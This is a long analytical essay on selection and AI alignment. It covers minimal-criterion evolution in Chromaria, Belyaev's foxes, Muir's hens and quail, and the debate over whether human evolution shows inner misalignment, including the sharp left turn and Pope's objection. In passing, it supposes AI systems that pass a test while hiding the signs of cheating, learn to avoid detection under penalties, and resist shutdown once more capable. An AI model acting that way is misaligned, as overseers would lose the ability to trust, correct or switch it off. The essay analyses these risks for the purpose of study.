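Most of these researchers selected for the highest possible score. An alternative is to set a threshold, called a minimal criterion, and let anything that passes it reproduce. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) describes Chromaria, a simulated world built to study this approach. Each creature is a small coloured image steered by a neural network. To reproduce, it has to move away from its birthplace and settle somewhere with colours similar to its own, but it doesn't have to match them better than other creatures do. Its body then stays in place, which gives later creatures new colours to match.

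Soros and Stanley first tested whether those new opportunities mattered. In half of their 20 runs, creatures couldn't sense one another, so they could match only the world's original colours. After 50,000 reproductions, the paths of creatures that could sense one another varied more than the paths of those that couldn't, by a factor of about 2.5 in one version of the world and 3.4 in another. As in the still flasks, much of the variety depended on organisms creating opportunities for others.

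In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground. They sorted creatures into 216 colour groups and counted how many groups appeared during runs of 350,000 reproductions.

| Match required | Runs | Average colour groups reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world barely changed |
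| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped trying to settle, and change ended |

The runs with no selection criterion collapsed because every creature left offspring whatever it did, so nothing removed mutations that damaged behaviour. These runs are a poor model of life on Earth, where an organism has always had to survive and copy itself.

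Selecting by a threshold differs from selecting for the highest score. Suppose 100 creatures match their surroundings by 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. If only the best ten may breed, the parents all score 91 or more, and repeating the rule keeps raising the population's scores. With a threshold of 75 per cent, 26 creatures may breed, and one that scores 76 may breed on the same terms as one that scores 100. Designs that the top-ten rule would eliminate can therefore survive and lead to something new.

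Consistent with this, Soros and colleagues found that a stricter threshold acts much like stronger selection pressure. However, they didn't run Chromaria with a maximised score, so their results only compare thresholds with one another. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, used thresholds to evolve mazes together with neural networks that solve them. Each network had to solve at least one maze, and each maze had to be solvable by at least one network (*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes the rule). A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes through them.

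Giving everything above a threshold an equal right to reproduce is like giving every acceptable outcome the same top score. It removes the reward for extreme results but doesn't fix a bad measure. GenProg's empty list passed the sorting tests, so a pass mark would have admitted it too. Optimisation also continues under a threshold. In the runs with a criterion, the share of creatures that settled successfully roughly doubled, presumably because the more reliably a lineage passed, the more descendants it left. Cheating would therefore spread if it were the most reliable way to pass.

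### Foxes and dogs

In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes to study how animals become domesticated. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. The team bred only foxes that were friendly towards a human experimenter, for example those that whined and wagged their tails. About 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females qualified in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

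Belyaev's selection for friendliness worked. Most of the original foxes reacted to people with fear, aggression or both, but within several generations the experiment had produced foxes that sought people out. *Human Social Evolution* lists other changes that accompanied friendliness, including floppy ears, curly tails, shorter legs and snouts, new coat patterns, and mating outside the usual season. Belyaev did not select for any of these traits, though he had predicted that physical changes would accompany the change in behaviour.

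Later researchers have questioned how much of this list resulted from selection for friendliness. The founders came from foxes that had lived in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of them to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had foxes with beautiful fur that could reproduce in captivity. Some of the traits might therefore have been present, perhaps common, before Belyaev began. The article also describes problems with the evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a standard set of traits that appear in tame animals. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that domesticated animals share traits but attributes these traits to changes in how the animals reproduce.

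The criticism affects the by-products much more than the main result, since a farmed fox that bites is still very different from one that wags its tail. It makes the foxes weaker evidence that selecting for one trait reliably produces a particular set of other traits.

Dogs are often the model for the supposed domestication syndrome. According to *The taming of the neural crest*, most domesticated mammals show only some of its features, whereas dogs show all of them and vary widely in snout length, coat colour and behaviour. This variety shows how much people can change a species in many ways at once. But nobody kept an unselected line for comparison or recorded what each breeder was trying to achieve, so it is often impossible to tell which traits breeders selected for and which changed as a side effect.

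### Hens and quail

Hens in shared cages often peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to reduce the damage. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes William Muir's attempt, begun in 1982, to breed hens that could live together without beak trimming. He housed hens that shared a father together in a cage, and selected or rejected the whole family according to how it did as a group.

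Between the second and sixth generations, the yearly death rate fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, close to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens living one to a cage. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. Egg weight didn't change.

Breeding from the best individual layers can reduce total egg production. In a hypothetical cage of nine hens, a calm hen among calm neighbours lays 200 eggs a year. An aggressive hen lays 20 more but reduces every other hen's output by 10. If one hen is aggressive, she lays 220 eggs and the others lay 190 each. A breeder who picks the best layer picks her, although the cage total has fallen from 1,800 to 1,740. An aggressive hen lays more than the calm hens in her cage however many aggressive ones there are, so the breeder keeps selecting for aggression. When all nine hens are aggressive,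 each lays only 140 eggs.

Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, report that in earlier work with hens, individually selected birds laid fewer eggs over the year, pulled out one another's feathers and died more often, while group-selected birds had nearly perfect plumage. They describe that work as a direct comparison that started from the same population. But Muir's 1996 paper compares the group-selected line with unselected hens kept alone, and in a companion paper Craig and Muir (1996) add a commercial strain, which had its own breeding history. Differences between these flocks could have causes besides the method of selection.

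The quail experiment is a cleaner test. Muir and colleagues selected two lines of quail for body weight at 43 days, keeping food, crowding and the strength of selection the same. In both lines, they used the same formula to estimate each bird's genetic merit from its own weight and its relatives' weights, counting birds that died as weighing nothing. The only planned difference was that one line lived in cages of 16 relatives and the other in cages of 16 birds from different families.

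Over 17 rounds of selection, birds caged with relatives gained 1.30 grams a round, and those in mixed cages gained 0.13 grams. Deaths were 6.6 per cent among relatives and 8.5 per cent in mixed cages. A bully in a family cage harms its own relatives, which lowers the estimate of its genetic merit as well as theirs, whereas in a mixed cage it harms other families. The researchers changed which birds lived together, so the same measure now reflected harm that it had previously left out. This is often easier than writing a better measure, since nobody had to define bullying or watch for it.

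Choosing whole families, as Muir did with the hens, leaves fewer families to breed from, which increases inbreeding and limits later progress. Muir and colleagues prefer to rank individual birds and house them with relatives, which gives much of the same benefit while breeding from a wider range of families.

Selecting for different production traits can have opposite side effects. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selection for more eggs has produced more dominant and aggressive hens, while feed-efficient hens were less aggressive in one study. Selecting pigs for fast, lean growth favoured more fearful lines with a stress disorder, and some had pale, watery meat. A breeder who measures only growth won't discover these problems until the animals are under stress or the meat goes on sale.

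### Limits on animals that did not understand them

Belyaev and Muir could hold a population close to a target because they decided which animals mated, looked at the results, and chose again in the next generation. Belyaev didn't need a mathematical definition of friendliness, because a person standing at the cage could recognise it. These methods changed how common a trait was, but they didn't guarantee that any particular animal would have it. In the sixth generation, nearly one in eleven of Muir's hens still died.

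The breeders could also take behaviour more or less at face value, because the foxes did not know they were being tested. If a frightened fox had understood Belyaev's test, it could have wagged its tail in order to be bred, and tail-wagging would have been much weaker evidence of tameness. The tame foxes had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, which is physical evidence that they were less afraid (*Being a Dog* reviews the findings).

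Ofria's organisms show that a population can get round a test without understanding it. The population needed only some difference between the test and normal life, and mutations that happened to exploit it. But this took many generations of trial and error, and Ofria could see from the rising copying rates that something was wrong. An agent that understood the test could behave well in it at the first attempt, and might also avoid producing the rising numbers that would give it away. None of these experiments can show how well a limit would hold against such an agent, which matters when comparing AI training with selective breeding.

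An AI's ability to understand instructions could also help the people who set its limits. Muir had to breed several generations of hens to reduce the pecking because hens can't understand an instruction to stop.

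## Whether humans still serve what selection favoured

Unlike a hen, which can't learn what its breeder is selecting for, people can learn what natural selection favoured in their ancestors. But the biologist William Hamilton only worked out the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964, and hardly anyone since has made maximising their inclusive fitness their aim in life. In chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a warning about what AI companies will get when they train a system towards a goal. Some of their critics see humans as a success instead, since there are now more than eight billion of them.

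### From hoarded nuts to contraception

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, the book's online supplement on this chapter, starts with squirrels. Food is scarce in winter, and many of squirrels' ancestors starved before they could mate in spring. Those with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, and over many generations the instinct became a compulsion. A squirrel doesn't hide nuts in order to have offspring, and it may not know that the nuts will feed it later.

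In principle, a squirrel could want only to pass on its genes and work out that it should store food. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a squirrel would probably do better, since it would choose hiding places it could remember. They mention a few studies in which real squirrels left more than 70 per cent of their nuts unrecovered. But the reasoning squirrel would need to have the concepts of winter, eating and mating, and to understand how they connect. Its ancestors had to survive winter long before any of them had a brain capable of that. Mutations could easily produce a slight urge to bury things, and selection built on that.

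Human taste has a similar history. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky points out that an animal can eat an apple because it tastes good, without foreseeing that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, that the fat helps it survive the winter, and that it can then mate in spring. For our ancestors, sweetness correlated with nutrition and nutrition with reproduction, so a liking for sweet things was an indirect proxy for reproduction. Then people learned to make food more tempting than anything their ancestors ate. According to the supplement, someone who ate only the tastiest food available today would find it harder to attract a mate and have children.

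Contraception is the more striking example because sex is closely connected with reproduction. The dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* opens with an earlier version of the argument, in which Soares observes that when people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex in order to increase it, and instead invented condoms.

In the last step of the case, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever internal mechanism most easily improves behaviour, so a trained AI will end up with drives that match its developers' wishes only under the conditions of its training. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote this passage in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* and complain that the chapter supports its conclusion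 with parables and almost no experimental evidence. Even if training resembles selection, the argument depends on whether Yudkowsky and Soares have described the human case correctly.

### How many children people have

World fertility has fallen in six decades from about 5.3 children per woman to about 2.2 (James, 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). A population with low death rates needs about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. United Nations figures put 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68 per cent of the world's people, below that level (Space Daily, 2026, *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries*). Annual births peaked at 146.1 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132.1 million by 2023, according to IFFS Lens, a website that charts the UN's data.

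The world's population is still growing. The UN's 2024 projections, in their medium scenario, have it peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it to peak at about 9 billion in 2056, and estimate that world fertility may already have fallen below replacement in 2026. They also found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting floor in any of them, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News's report on their paper, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026).

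These figures show that most people have far fewer children than they could, but not that people have stopped wanting them. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* points out that many people who could spend all their time on protected sex or drugs choose to raise a family. In one 2022 survey, 78 per cent of respondents had children or wanted them. A human baby dies without years of care, so selection favoured a desire to look after children as well as a desire for sex. Contraception makes the desire for sex fail as a proxy for reproduction, but it doesn't remove the desire to look after children, which partly makes up for that failure.

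### Almost nobody tries to maximise fitness

The claim that people don't pursue genetic fitness as such is older than the debate about AI. In the 1970s, some researchers summed up human social behaviour by saying that people strive to spread their genes. An article in Discover magazine calls this obviously wrong, because people use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy.

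Soares tests the same claim with thought experiments in *humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In one, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that would spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. A true fitness maximiser would gladly accept. In another, your children could move from flesh to silicon and leave their genomes behind. Most parents would go on loving them. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller agrees in a comment that humans don't maximise fitness. He says his field rejected the idea in the late 1980s in favour of a picture of many separate adaptations, each tied to something that usually correlated with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

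Some people come closer to maximising their genetic fitness. In *some humans are fitness maximizers*, a mother says that after having children she began to experience herself as part of an "intergenerational organism". Another contributor replies that a real maximiser would have felt this before the pregnancy, about her cousins and their children, in proportion to the genes she shared with them (an eighth for a cousin, a sixteenth for a cousin's child). Some men repeatedly donate sperm for little or no money, and a few have hundreds of offspring, but very few men do this, although most could at least try.

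### Counting copies

Jacob Cannell accepts nearly all of this but draws the opposite of the usual conclusion. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) scores species by the number of copies of their genes, with a typical great ape species at 1 and humans above 10,000. On this view, a critic who examines people's motives is finding fault with one detail of a design that has produced a near-record result. Cannell also doubts that a brain running on about 20 watts could calculate fitness well enough to be guided by it. If it couldn't, a good solution would be a set of drives that usually lead to children.

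A critic who writes as TekhneMakre replied that selection favours genes for increasing their share of the population relative to rival genes, not for raising the total number of copies. In the reply's example, gene A helps its carriers but slightly harms every member of the species, and gene B does the reverse.

Suppose that in a population without gene A or gene B, each organism leaves one surviving offspring on average. Carriers of A leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers in the same population, but A also reduces everyone's offspring as it spreads, by up to 10 per cent when all carry it. Carriers of B leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than non-carriers, but B increases everyone's offspring as it spreads, also by up to 10 per cent.

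| Gene and share of carriers | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier |
|---|---|---|
| A, 1% | 1.049 | 0.999 |
| A, 50% | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| A, 99% | 0.946 | 0.901 |
| B, 99% | 1.044 | 1.099 |
| B, 50% | 0.998 | 1.050 |
| B, 1% | 0.951 | 1.001 |

Carriers of A do better than their neighbours in every row, including the one where the population is shrinking by more than 5 per cent a generation. A goes from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 94 generations, and to 99 per cent in about 188. B starts at 99 per cent of a population that is growing because of B, and still drops to half in about 90 generations.

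Muir's hens are a real case like A. The aggressive hens laid more than their cage-mates, while the cage as a whole laid less. Trees are another. The first bush to grow a trunk shades its neighbours and takes more of the water and nutrients. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and have less energy left for fruit.

Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger units. If 1,000 organisms that all carry A start on one island and 1,000 that all carry B start on another, after 20 generations the first island has about 320 and the second about 2,400, so B makes up 88 per cent of the total. Cannell adds that organisms have evolved many defences against genes that spread at the expense of everything around them. Selection between groups does happen, but it requires groups that stay largely separate, because a few organisms without B arriving on the second island would start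 to displace B. TekhneMakre argues that the great majority of the selection that shaped humans took place between members of the same population.

TekhneMakre has the better account of how selection works, but that doesn't make relative share a good measure of success. Cannell points out that if a gene cut a population from a million to ten, and all ten survivors carried it, the gene would have a perfect score by that measure. Relative share predicts which genes will spread, but a gene can spread until its species goes extinct.

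The large human population therefore doesn't show that people behave as selection within a population would favour. If people average 2.2 children, someone who has two contributes a slightly smaller than average share of the next generation's genes, whatever the size of the population.

### A target that keeps moving

Fitness may be better understood as a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a given moment, though both of these measures treat it as a constant goal of selection. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 36 pale ones, 48 in between and 16 dark ones. The breeder lets all the pale moths breed, three quarters of the middle group and half the dark ones. If one gene controls colour, the frequency of its pale variant rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent in the next generation. A biologist could calculate that the pale variant had the higher fitness, but the breeder chose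 the moths by colour and did not need to know about fitness.

Natural selection has no breeder, so the traits it favours change with the surroundings. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds had more trouble seeing them. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Each colour raised fitness in certain conditions, but neither would make a moth pursue fitness in general.

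If this is right, we should ask whether people still have the particular traits that selection favoured in their ancestors. Mostly they do. They love their children, get jealous, enjoy stories and company, and like being good at things, including new things such as computer games. Family size also fits an old pattern. Children are a burden to foragers but provide labour for farmers, and foragers tend to have smaller families. Some foraging peoples limited their families through infanticide or neglect long before modern contraception. So today's small families might come from an ancient way of weighing children against other things, operating in a rich society where children cost a lot and earn nothing.

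The argument is weakest where it relies on infanticide, which is a very poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already been through a physically demanding and dangerous pregnancy. Cheap, reliable contraception is new, and there is no reason to think that selection adjusted how people weigh having children to account for it.

The reply also leaves most of the original argument intact. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that old drives persisted while technology changed what they led to, not that new drives appeared. People have always feared disease, but that fear led them to eradicate smallpox only in the twentieth century, with the help of new knowledge. Nobody could have predicted this from the previous 100,000 years of human behaviour alone. The persistence of a drive is reassuring only if its new consequences are also acceptable, as the eradication of smallpox was to people.

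### Traits and molecules

Soares's question about silicon children assumes that selection favoured the spread of DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes this. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA, or it can mean a unit of heredity, the thing that makes offspring resemble their parents. An animal could make several spare copies of its genome in every cell at very little cost. If selection favoured copies of the molecule, nearly all animals would do this, but generally they make no more than they need, and human red blood cells even get rid of theirs. What spreads under selection is the inherited trait, and DNA happens to be what carries it. (There are exceptions, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome.)

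On this view, a person who doesn't care about DNA but wants the future to include people like themselves is close to wanting what selection favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares had granted that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but asked whether anyone cares about genes specifically. According to the essay, propagating one's genes means passing on one's traits.

That correction seems right, and it weakens the silicon example. If the silicon children inherited their parents' traits and passed them on, it's no longer obvious that the parents' love had diverged from what selection favoured. The correction does less to narrow the gap between what ordinary parents want and what selection favoured. Many of the traits that parents hope to hand down, such as a language or a religion, spread by teaching, and an adopted child can learn them as well as any other. Parents can also want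 descendants like themselves without wanting as many as possible. A couple who could have had six children may be entirely satisfied with two, though the difference is enormous in terms of selection.

On a still broader view, which doesn't require heredity, selection favours whatever tends to exist and keep existing. People may do very well at that, perhaps spreading to other galaxies. They would do so with urges that suited life 200,000 years ago, which would be surprising if those urges were as fragile as the argument implies.

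This standard is hard to fail, since even a rock at the bottom of a mountain goes on existing. As TekhneMakre says in the dialogue with Cannell, power is useful for almost any purpose, so a species that gains power and multiplies for a while need not have inherited any particular aim. According to the instrumental convergence argument, power would be just as widely useful to AI systems. An AI that survived and spread would meet this standard whatever happened to the people who built it.

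### Animal brains as a working example

The human case looks less unusual if we include other animals. For about 540 million years, evolution has produced brains that sense and act far faster than genes can change, and those brains have mostly kept animals fed and led them to breed. In one sense, evolution has already solved the alignment problem, because a slow, simple process has repeatedly produced something much faster and more capable that still serves what selection favours.

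In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated how this might come about. Their creatures lived among food, obstacles and predators, and each had two neural networks. One chose actions and could learn during the creature's life. The other, fixed at birth, rated the creature's situation, and the first learned only from those ratings because the simulated world supplied no rewards. A creature that inherited a bad rating network became better at harmful things, such as running straight at predators. Over many generations, selection improved the rating networks, and learning then made the creatures good at surviving.

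Selection produced animals with many separate drives, such as eating, mating, avoiding predators and protecting young, and these often conflict. A gazelle wants to eat green shoots but also to keep away from lions. One possible explanation is that no animal could learn from its eventual reproductive success, because the evidence arrives far too late. Many insects, for example, die before their young hatch. If so, a developer hoping to align an AI with one master objective may be attempting something that selection never produced.

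This success involved countless deaths. The animals alive today descend from those whose drives happened to work, and the rest died. Selection is therefore a poor model for a developer who can't risk a single serious failure. The number of deaths is weaker evidence of how hard the problem is, since selection solves every problem by trial and error, including ones that an engineer would find easy.

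### Disagreements about facts and about the yardstick

Most people in this dispute would agree that there are a great many humans, that few of them try to maximise their fitness, and that most want some children, but that humans have far fewer than they could. By the end of their dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, arguing that evolution isn't an agent and has no goals for the future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for cases where a powerful process selects for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. Cannell insisted that selection is an optimiser and that only the score matters.

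These positions answer two questions that AI terminology distinguishes: whether humans are inner misaligned, and whether the outcome is still acceptable. Nearly all humans are inner misaligned, like the maze agent that learned to head for red things instead of doors. But by the standard of spreading genes, a world with eight billion copies of the human genome is surely acceptable. As of 2026, then, humans are a case of inner misalignment without disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on the misalignment, and Cannell's relies on the absence of disaster.

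Some of the disagreement is factual. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that humans with a stronger urge to reproduce might have ended up fewer in number, because humans' other interests led to industry and the population explosion. One reader objects that nobody could measure this, whereas anybody can see that humans today have many more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. The reader is right that the claim is untestable, but for the same reason nobody can rule it out.

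TekhneMakre thinks people's stated intentions are already evidence about the larger factual question of what happens next, since many people hope to replace biological reproduction with something else when they can. Cannell calls it circular to count a disaster that hasn't happened. I don't think it's circular to use what people say they want as evidence of what they'll do, but the evidence is weak because few of them have had the chance to act on it.

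Low fertility would take a very long time to undo the success that Cannell counts. If women had 1.8 children on average, when 2.1 would keep the population level, each generation would be about 14 per cent smaller than the last. A peak of 9 billion would fall to about 1.9 billion after ten generations, or some 300 years. Reaching 300,000, a plausible number for a great ape, would take about 67 generations. Selection would have time to respond, because an inherited variant with a 10 per cent advantage could spread from 1 per cent to most of the population in that time, and groups with large families would grow too. But the fall from 5.3 children to 2.2 took only two or three generations, and in three generations the same variant would spread only from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Over the next few centuries, culture and technology will matter far more than any genetic response.

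Cannell also limits the comparison. People vary greatly in how much they want children, but the extremes average out in a large population, so a species can serve its genes well even if most individuals do not. This averaging would not happen if a single AI suddenly took over the world. Cannell compares that to one medieval person gaining magical powers, estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that human genes would still do reasonably well in that case, and calls the remaining risk high.

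### One case, judged by its survivors

Humans are the only species known to have understood selection and invented ways around it. Their case shows that a process can select very strongly for one result and still produce a capable agent that wants other things. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that much. The human case can't show how often this happens, or how far such an agent's behaviour usually drifts from the selected result.

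The success half of the case is also a biased sample, like the history of life on Earth, because a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing would leave nobody to discuss it. Cannell recognises this and offers an independent check. If such failures were common, the Earth should hold the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, and nobody has found any. But humans are the only species known to have become intelligent enough to leave such ruins, so their absence is weak evidence that these failures are rare.

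The case that humans have stopped serving what selection favoured is also incomplete. Effective contraception has been widely available for only a few generations, and people can't yet move their children into silicon or redesign their own desires. Soares predicts what agents will do once they have options like these, and there is still almost no human evidence about that.

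## Whether training an AI resembles natural selection

How much AI developers can learn from human evolution depends on how closely their training methods resemble natural selection. Critics of the comparison point to differences between the two, which its defenders usually accept but don't think matter.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point extend to new situations much further than its good behaviour does. He expects some team to train a system that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without having trained it for its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the moon although natural selection had never favoured better rocket engineers. Soares calls this generalisation the sharp left turn, and he expects the system's good behaviour to prove shallow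 at the same moment.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. Its training still stops it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, but no longer makes it accept shutdown.

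The difference arises partly because many kinds of task require the same accurate thinking. An AI that adds up wrongly will make mistakes with money, bricks and rocket fuel, and correcting any of these mistakes improves its arithmetic. No comparable correction moves its goals towards what people want, because accurate thinking serves almost any goal equally well. Training doesn't correct the maze agent that heads for red things as long as every door is red. Staying switched on is also useful for almost any goal, so an AI that gets better at planning has more reason to overcome a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

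Human evolution is the example for both halves of the prediction. Humans used machines to fly faster and higher, and carry more cargo, than any other animal. Their goals did not change to match. People came to understand genetic fitness, but they didn't start eating for its sake. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of good meals with calculations about fitness.

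A reader's comment under the post questions whether accurate thinking and determined pursuit of goals must develop together. Before the industrial revolution, someone might have argued that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, that people would soon control huge amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create huge amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making a person-sized amount of matter takes far more energy than people can generate. AI systems might likewise become superb at science well before they pursue goals coherently enough to resist shutdown.

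Soares doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against the prediction, since OpenMind's system gave good answers too. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AI systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance which thresholds. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early warning he expects has already arrived. His argument therefore relies heavily on the human example. The same reader observes that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one difference between evolution and AI development, so no one can tell from the example which proposals will fail without first examining the differences.

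### What the two processes adjust, and how

How closely AI training seems to resemble natural selection depends on which features one considers. Critics most often suggest comparing training to selective breeding or to a person's own learning instead.

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Gradient descent | A person's own learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes | Genomes | The model's internal numbers | Connections in the brain |
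| Source of feedback | Number of descendants | The breeder's choice of parents | A slope for every number | Errors and rewards inside the brain |
| Who chooses the surroundings | Nobody | The breeder | The developer | Partly parents and teachers |
| Who decides what earns a reward | Nobody | The breeder | The developer | Mostly the genes |

A genome builds a brain, which then learns for decades. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* maintains that no genome could ensure that a person would grow up to want something as abstract as genetic fitness, regardless of their surroundings. If that is right, selection's failure to produce such adults is weak evidence that developers will fail, because developers adjust the trained network itself. Nobody is trying to build a safe AI by the equivalent of selection's method, which would be to choose only the network's layout and a few settings, such as the size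 of each training step, and hope that the right goals emerged.

How much this difference matters depends partly on how far genes, rather than learning, determine what adults want, which is unsettled. The researcher Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), writes that evolution mostly designs a learning method, including the brain's layout and reward system. He contrasts this with a school of thought, associated with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that gives less importance to learning within a lifetime, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If genes fix most of what adults want, a genome is more like a trained model than the critics say.

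Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from the text in front of it, without any change to its internal numbers. On Buckman's view, a newly released model is like a newborn with a rich set of instincts, and people would have to judge it partly by what it learns afterwards.

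Developers also give much more detailed feedback than selection does. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, treats human drives as the result of sparse rewards. Selection favoured genes that spread, without specifying what those genes should do, so the drives that were easiest to build could evolve. Developers train a language model on billions of examples of the right output, and Simplicia argues that this leaves far less room for odd drives. Developers can also change the training data, for instance by adding blue doors to the maze if they notice that all the doors are red.

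Developers can also penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it, whereas natural selection never corrected fitness-reducing behaviour within a person's lifetime. This only helps with behaviour that developers notice and recognise as bad, and a penalty can lead a system to avoid detection, as happened with Ofria's digital organisms.

The last difference is whether the system can have a concept of the goal. Human drives were in place long before anyone had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't have attached a desire to that concept. A language model learns from its training text what people mean by honesty or harm before developers do most of the training that shapes its conduct, so they can try to attach its behaviour to concepts it already has. But having a concept doesn't make an agent care about it, and a model that can explain honesty can also write convincing lines for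 a liar.

### When selection and gradient descent coincide

Under restrictive assumptions, natural selection takes the same average path as gradient descent. The assumptions are that an organism splits in two, with tiny random changes to the offspring's genomes, and that only one offspring, more likely the fitter one, survives to split again. Each genome is a fixed-length list of numbers that can vary continuously, and the fitness of a given list never changes. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and organisms don't exchange genes.

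Changes that don't affect fitness are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out over many generations. The average step is therefore in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent calculates the same direction, except that it reduces error instead of increasing fitness. The result extends to larger populations if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next appears. It can also hold when organisms exchange genes, if the genes mix throughout the population, mutations stay tiny and fitness stays fixed.

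*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) likewise describes a class of evolutionary algorithms that is equivalent in certain settings to stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual form of gradient descent, and it estimates the slope from a random batch of examples.

Most of the assumptions don't hold for real organisms. An animal's fitness depends on what its neighbours do, as with Muir's hens, which makes selection more like training a chess program against copies of itself. Populations also split into species, whereas a single training run follows one path. Genomes change in discrete steps, and some mutations are much more common than others.

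"Equivalent" is too strong even when the assumptions hold, because the two processes are random in different ways. Suppose every training example pushes two of a model's numbers in the same direction, sometimes both up and sometimes both down. Gradient descent on a batch of examples will always move them in the same direction, but random mutations will often move them in opposite directions. This difference affects which solution a method finds and how quickly.

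The difference in speed is enormous. Suppose someone tries two opposite random changes to a model with n numbers and always keeps the better one. For small changes, the average progress compared with an exact gradient step of the same length is:

relative progress ≈ √(2 ÷ (π × n))

With a billion numbers, this is about 1 in 40,000. The method moves in the right direction on average, but it is too crude to train a large language model on today's computers.

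The equivalence is therefore a fair answer to anyone who rejects the comparison only because selection doesn't calculate slopes. It doesn't address the objection about what is adjusted, because the organisms in the calculation never learn during their lives.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

The best-known argument against the sharp left turn centres on that missing lifetime of learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that human abilities rose sharply for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

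In most species, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in the genome carry over. Human culture lets people also pass on some of what they learn. To estimate the effect, Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, compared with one step of selection. If only one part in 10,000 of the learning survives in culture, and each adjustment gains as much information as one step of selection, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

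On this account, the jump came from culture rather than from a sudden change in brains, which had been improving smoothly for a long time. Selection had passed on almost nothing that brains learned, and culture allowed that learning to be passed on. The estimate is very rough, because nobody knows how to compare a change in a brain with a change in a genome. But even if the figure were a thousand times too high, culture would still be 100 times faster than selection.

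AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. In 2023, they got the best results by using most of their computing power on one large training run, rather than training millions of small models and deleting each one. Pope doubts that tuning the design of OpenAI's GPT-4 used as much computing power in total as its final training run. Researchers had tried methods that nest one learning process inside another. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner process as on the outer one, and researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

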